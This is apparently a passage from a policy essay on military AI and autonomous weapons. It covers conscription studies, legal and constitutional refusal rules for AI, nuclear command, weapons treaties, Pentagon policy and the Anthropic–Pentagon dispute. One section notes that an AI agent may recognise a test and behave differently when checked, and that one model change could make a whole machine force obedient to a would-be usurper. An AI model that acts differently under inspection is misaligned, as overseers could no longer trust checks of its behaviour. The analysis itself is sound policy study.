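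The second result doesn't show that removing the pilot makes much difference, because bomber crews also face less danger than infantry. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Governments could therefore fight wars with few casualties on their own side long before they could automate their armies.

People's survey answers also seem to have little effect on what governments do. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies (2024) counted how often each of 177 states began a dispute between 1816 and 2011 by threatening, displaying or using force against another state. States with conscription were no less likely to do so, and states with a larger share of their people in the armed forces were more likely to. For the United States in 2011, his model predicts a 22 per cent chance of starting a dispute involving the use of force if the military were made up of volunteers,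 and a 24.5 per cent chance if there were conscription. The uncertainty around each figure is far larger than the difference between them.

Margulies suggests that conscription may threaten too few people to restrain a government. Draftees made up about a fifth of the Americans who served in the armed forces during the main years of the Vietnam War, and more than 57 per cent of eligible men legally avoided service. Conscript armies looked more restrained than volunteer armies only where more than about 4 per cent of the population served, which is very rare.

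His study can't rule out a restraining effect. States that expect a war are more likely both to introduce conscription and to start a dispute, and this could hide some reluctance among their citizens. Still, there is little sign in nearly two centuries of data that governments with conscripts are more peaceful. Drones may make it easier to win public approval for a small operation, but conscription does not seem to have provided a strong restraint on war for them to remove.

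### Wars that still need people

Governments may need soldiers in any case. Ferguson warns that Western armed forces are shrinking because their leaders assume that machines will make up the difference. The British Army fell from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. The United States had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, roughly as many as its army alone had in 1955. Ferguson recalls that some Americans in the 1950s thought nuclear weapons had made land armies obsolete, but the weapons were of little use in smaller wars. He also cites a British analyst's 2017 forecast, which proved badly wrong, that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.

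The war in Ukraine supports Ferguson so far. Both sides use drones but still need people to hold ground, move supplies, and fly and repair the machines. In 2024, Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilising men from 27 to 25. In January 2026, its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without permission and that the authorities were looking for about 2 million men who had avoided service.

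Ukraine's need for soldiers may have given its citizens some influence. In July 2025 thousands of people protested against a law that reduced the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, and parliament reversed the law nine days after passing it. But the European Union, whose money Ukraine needed, also objected, so it is unclear how much the need for soldiers contributed. That need has also restricted men's freedom, because the government has barred most men of military age from leaving the country since 2022.

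Russia's government has reduced its dependence on citizens who are reluctant to fight. It mobilised about 300,000 men in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Since then, the government has relied mainly on volunteers who receive large payments, as well as on prisoners and, for a time, troops from North Korea. The mobilisation showed that people could harm the government by leaving, but it responded by spending money rather than granting rights.

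Ferguson's argument concerns wars for survival between opponents with similar technology. Controlling a city is a smaller task than winning such a war. A government could conscript 500,000 people to fight abroad and still replace 10,000 police in its capital with machines. The soldiers at the front would have some leverage, but Ingesson and colleagues point out that they could hardly turn against their own government during the war, since leaving their posts would let the enemy advance. The continuing need for soldiers in large wars therefore gives citizens only weak protection in peacetime.

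### Machines that refuse orders

If machines replace soldiers and police, their designers could try to build in some of the human ability to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. They want to prevent "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. They would place legal duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person, and think the case for requiring obedience to the law is especially strong for agents that exercise government power.

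Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, the AI company Anthropic warns that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. Its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether people gained power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still limit that power, and whether they are acting openly.

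The two proposals would fail in different circumstances. A president who controlled parliament could make repression legal, and an agent that followed the letter of the law might then assist her. An agent that judged legitimacy could refuse, but this gives more influence to the company that wrote the standard. Honest people can also disagree about whether an emergency decree is legitimate, and a model trained by one of them would apply that person's view everywhere it was deployed.

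No one has tested either proposal against a real attempt to seize power. A model's refusal to answer a question about planning a coup is poor evidence of what it would do inside a ministry, where it might receive only a request to change a guard schedule or freeze a bank account. Soldiers face this problem too, but they can talk to one another and see what is happening around them.

### Warning a soldier or stopping one

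Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, consider a machine that would restrain soldiers instead of replacing them. They begin with the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese civilians. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed several times to help villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the people he was rescuing. Probasco and Jang imagine a future drone overhead that could recognise civilians and intervene as Thompson did.

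How much choice the soldiers kept would depend on the drone's powers. If it only relayed pictures, it would be a tool. If it told the lieutenant that the villagers were unarmed and urged him to cease fire, it would be what Probasco and Jang call a coach, and he could still ignore it. He would have less freedom if the drone reported him to headquarters. If it threatened to shoot, it would be an enforcer and leave him no real choice.

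A warning could increase a soldier's agency by giving him information he lacked. A drone that threatened him for shooting civilians would reduce it, though few people would regret that he had lost the ability to murder a child. The harder problem is that the same drone could force soldiers to fire, because someone with access to its settings could make it threaten them for refusing to shoot.

The drone would also give headquarters more power over the soldiers on the ground. That might have helped at My Lai, where soldiers in the village made the worst decisions, but it would not help against a president who gives an unlawful order. Probasco and Jang note that senior leaders in Russia and China might prefer technical systems to junior officers whose judgement they don't trust. To protect citizens from their rulers, the drone would have to report to someone outside the chain of command, such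 as a judge or a parliamentary committee.

### Writing, checking and removing a refusal

An army will tolerate a system that refuses orders only if it refuses rarely. Suppose a system receives 50,000 lawful orders a year and wrongly refuses one in 1,000, and also receives one order that it should refuse. Officers would see about 50 mistaken refusals for every correct one. They would soon ask for an override, which would also work on the correct refusal. An enemy could cause more mistaken refusals by disguising fighters as civilians.

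Engineers could reduce this problem by limiting refusals to a few clear cases, such as using weapons against a country's own parliament. A legislature would be the best body to choose these cases, because it can debate the list in public and voters can replace its members. If the president's officials wrote the list, they could leave out acts she might want to commit. A private company would have less reason to leave them out, unless its owners were taking part in those acts.

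Inspectors would then need to check that the refusals worked. They could give a system unlawful orders in unannounced exercises, but an AI agent may recognise a test, and interpretability research can't yet establish whether it would also refuse real orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes interpretability methods as too immature to provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a successful test would apply only to the version tested, so inspectors would also need to make unannounced checks comparing a digital fingerprint of that version with the software on the machines in service.

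Having more machines would add little protection for citizens, because 10,000 drones that run the same model will probably all refuse a given order or all obey it. One successful change to the model could make the whole force obedient much faster than a president could retrain 100,000 soldiers.

Making the refusals impossible to remove would be dangerous too, since a faulty system might treat a newly elected government as a usurper. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task, but not to resist people with proper authority who want to correct or shut it down. Whoever controls its training can therefore remove its refusals. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company says it has trained some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A government can also press for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

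One compromise would let a government remove a refusal only with the consent of both a court and the legislature, and only after 90 days' public notice. Citizens, officials and soldiers would have time to object before the machines would carry out the order. A president might try to avoid the delay by sending people to seize the computers that control the machines. The guards and engineers at those sites could still refuse her, so the legislature would have good reason to prevent her from appointing or dismissing them alone.

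## Whether states have kept limits on military automation

A legislature can forbid its army's machines to fire on parliament without worrying that a foreign rival will gain from the rule. Limits on weapons for use abroad are harder to keep, because the enemy may not share them. Dafoe's theory and the two-state game both explain why governments might drop such limits one after another. But governments have restrained dangerous weapons, sometimes for decades, and those cases suggest when restraint lasts.

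### Human control of nuclear weapons

Few governments have had a better reason to automate a decision than the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. American missiles in West Germany would be able to reach western Soviet cities in about ten minutes, and a first strike on Moscow might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to deal with this danger, and it entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying partly on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it.

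In a crisis, the Soviet leadership would switch Perimeter on. The system would then check whether sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could send up command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

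Soviet planners also considered a version without the crew and, by Yarynich's account, rejected it. So a state that feared destruction still kept people at the last step. Most of the evidence comes from a few people who worked on the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, but outsiders can't check how it works today.

It is less clear how much the crew could have decided. With headquarters silent, they would have had little information beyond the sensor readings that had put them in charge, although one of them might have doubted the system, as Petrov did. But the leaders in Moscow gained latitude, because they could count on retaliation even if they died and so had less reason to launch on a warning that might be false.

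Keeping the crew also had little military disadvantage. Retaliation from a bunker has to be certain but not especially fast, so removing the crew would have saved only a few minutes, and faulty sensors could then have started a nuclear war. In the two-state game, even a selfish state keeps its people when removing them would gain it so little and risk so much. The United States dealt with the same fear by keeping a general and his staff in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990. Nuclear weapons are therefore good evidence that states don't automate everything they can, but poor evidence about weapons for which speed matters more.

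Governments have since made some of this restraint explicit. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them. Russia doesn't seem to have made a comparable public promise. In late 2025, Russia and the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

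None of these promises provides for inspections. The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could keep the promise while relying on software to detect incoming missiles and rank her options.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such a statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government will keep people in control during a crisis. Statements are easy to make, so 90 per cent of the governments that would keep people in control make one, but so do 80 per cent of those that wouldn't. After hearing the statement, she should raise her estimate only to 53 per cent. Suppose instead that the government admitted foreign inspectors to its command posts, and that half of the governments that would keep people in control would do this, but only a tenth of the others. She should then raise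 her estimate from 50 to 83 per cent.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had deployed such weapons widely, although a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The US Army had been developing another until the Pentagon cancelled it that month. The ban has largely held for three decades. The United States, Russia and China joined it, and no army is known to have systematically blinded enemy soldiers with lasers.

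Blinding lasers were easy to give up. An army can stop enemy soldiers in many other ways, and the ban let it keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. Doctors could also recognise the injuries if an army broke the ban.

The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines required much more of its members, because many armies already owned and used these mines. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland destroyed about a million, finishing in 2015. Finland's destruction of its mines is better evidence of sincerity than the Lima statement, because it cost money and left Finland without a weapon it might need. The United States, Russia and China never joined, though the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991. In 2024, however, it agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

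The treaty came under strain after Russia invaded Ukraine and laid huge numbers of mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A member at war can't leave until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

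The competition argument predicts withdrawals like these when a rival outside an agreement becomes more dangerous. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. The five countries that left did so openly after parliamentary votes, so citizens could object before the change took effect. Competition was a strong reason for their politicians to leave, but they still had a choice.

A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without further human action. More advanced autonomous weapons are closer in military value to landmines than to blinding lasers, because a country that expects an invasion may badly want them. They are also harder to inspect than either. Inspectors can dig up a mine, but they can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its last attack. Four conditions helped the laser ban: militaries gave up little, the definition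 was clear, states agreed early and the major powers joined. Governments seeking a similar ban on autonomous weapons can still define them clearly, but they have little control over the other three conditions.

### What the American directive requires

A state can also limit its own armed forces without a treaty. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who chose the wood, the hour and the type of target might satisfy this requirement without seeing the lorry.

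The procedural requirements are stricter. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The policy doesn't apply to cyber operations or mines.

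The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 includes a new chapter on future targeting. According to Bloomberg News, the chapter contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move the commander from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

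That is close to an official endorsement of the competition argument, but the chapter describes what might happen and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them, so it does not specify how much a person monitoring the AI would have to understand.

When Bloomberg News asked about these changes, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It would be more reassuring if it specified which decisions count as critical and how long people have to make them.

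In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the existing policy, Directive 3000.09, by early December, so the 2023 version was apparently still in force. It is hard to be sure, because when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, the public learned of it only two months later, from journalists. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it could do so privately.

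Even a real delay would not necessarily show that officials wanted to keep the old limits, since they might agree on looser rules and still be arguing about the wording. The directive already permits autonomous weapons, so a new version could substantially change their use just by shortening the reviews.

### A command built around autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to acquire drones and robots faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October.

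Congress may not be able to stop the command itself. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise it, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. He did much the same with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the planners wrote in their memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

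The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Its name doesn't show that machines will choose targets, because a person can fly an unmanned drone by remote control. But the plan also includes new careers in robotics, and the Army wants to speed up the introduction of autonomous artillery, reconnaissance and resupply by the 2028 financial year. Officers whose promotions depend on these systems will probably defend them, which could make the arrangement harder to reverse even if rivals do nothing.

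Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war. A new weapon's early success can mislead people about what will win the next war, though that doesn't make cheap drones a bad investment.

Smaller rules can also change how much choice officials have. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes September 2026 instructions for getting counter-drone weapons to troops sooner. Officials must complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

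An official who doubts a system can still reject it, but approving it now takes less effort. In the northern brigade, a munition would not strike unless somebody approved it, whereas these instructions push officials towards approval. That pressure is easier to justify for defence against drones than for most other weapons, because a long review can leave soldiers unprotected. The memo leaves the rules for using the weapons in operations unchanged. But if the Pentagon applied the same approach to weapons that attack people, its reviewers could gradually lose discretion even if the reviews continued.

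### A supplier that refused

AI suppliers, as well as reviewers inside the Pentagon, can object to a military use of AI. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute tests whether a supplier can restrain a government that needs its product.

The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those two. They reached no agreement, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

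NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. He described the two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as covering broad areas of use. He objected to autonomous weapons because today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough. This limit is weaker than a refusal on principle because it would no longer be justified if the systems improved. His objection to surveillance doesn't depend on reliability in the same way, since more accurate software could give a government more power over its citizens.

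The Pentagon issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary.

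The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, but it doesn't exclude the company from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor.

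The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not seem to have decided whether to rehear the case.

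Events so far suggest that a supplier's veto is weak. Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon removed the company rather than accept them. Like Tilly's king once he had a machine that could find all the grain, the Pentagon had little reason to bargain with someone it could do without. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If that is right, the loss is at least ten times the value of the original contract, and other companies will notice. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal has delayed any autonomous weapon.

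A stronger company veto would not necessarily be good for citizens. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and a company that can stop mass surveillance could also stop a lawful defence. It would be better for Congress to require all suppliers to build in a particular refusal, which the court's reasoning leaves room for. The Pentagon would then find it much harder to treat that refusal as a risk created by one company.

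### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Most governments also say they want international rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted members to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

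The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference, Anews reports. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate these weapons. The resolution may have drawn more support partly because an instrument doesn't have to be binding.

Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, and advocacy groups blamed mostly Russia for obstructing that week's talks. Some governments think existing humanitarian law is enough without new obligations. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about what it requires when nobody knows exactly which target a weapon will strike, or when.

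On 21 November, the conference agreed to extend its expert group's work through 2027 and 2028. The experts will continue drafting an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2028 they will recommend what legal form it should take, so governments have not promised a treaty by then. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026.

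The Geneva conference works by consensus, so agreement is difficult even if opposition is rare. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, at least one would object 72 per cent of the time. Needing everyone's agreement helps countries that want to keep building the weapons, just as it protects a crowd when an order to fire needs 100 soldiers to obey.

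Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty this way after the convention had produced only weak rules on mines. Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. But such a treaty might begin without the United States and Russia, and recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that a powerful neighbour outside an agreement can lead members to leave it.

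### What the public accepts

Public opinion could help keep limits in place if politicians expected to lose votes by removing them. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a survey of 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images for supply routes to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

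Support fell as automation increased, and the fully autonomous system had the least support in all nine countries. People also preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system and did not extend to military AI in general. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive overall, followed by those who favoured military force.

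People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest these respondents may consider military AI necessary in a dangerous world. If so, fear of AI could encourage an arms race instead of restraining one, although a correlation in a single survey can't establish that.

The survey gives politicians some reason to keep a person in the loop, but less reason to make sure that person has a real choice. Voters who dislike fully autonomous weapons might accept a system with nominal human approval because they can't see how little time the approver has to decide. The respondents also answered before the war with Iran and the height of the Anthropic dispute, and the survey didn't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what people would accept during a war for survival.

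### What would count for or against inevitability

A prediction that states will eventually automate their weapons is testable only if it specifies when or under what conditions they will do so. Otherwise, however long states hold back, they could still automate later. A testable version would be that armies with reliable targeting software will stop requiring human approval within five years of starting to fight an equal opponent.

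Without such details, even a long delay means little. Suppose one forecaster thinks a state has a 5 per cent chance each year of removing human approval, and so will almost certainly remove it eventually, while another thinks it never will. If approval is still in place after ten years, an observer who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should still give the first forecaster a 37 per cent chance. Had the first forecaster predicted 20 per cent each year, that chance would be about 10 per cent. The state may also have delayed because the software didn't work or it couldn't afford to buy it, rather than out of restraint.

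The evidence for inevitability would be stronger if several states with different governments and laws removed human approval under similar pressure, where jamming hadn't forced them to, and gained an advantage from the removal itself. If states without serious rivals removed approval just as quickly, cost or fashion would explain the change better than competition.

The best evidence that armies won't inevitably remove human approval of attacks would be an army that kept it throughout a war with an equal opponent, even though it could have removed it and was losing targets by keeping it. An army that restored approval after an accident, while its rival stayed automated, would be nearly as persuasive. No public case clearly meets either description. The Soviet Union gave up too little by keeping a crew in Perimeter for that case to qualify, and the armies that insist on approval today have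 mostly not fought an equal. Ukraine and Russia are fighting such a war, but outsiders often can't tell which of their drones attacked without approval, or why.

A limit can also be worth having even if it eventually fails. Finland may lay mines again, but for about a decade it had none in its stockpile. If governments keep people in charge of lethal decisions for another ten years, they will have that time to train officers, test software and write laws.
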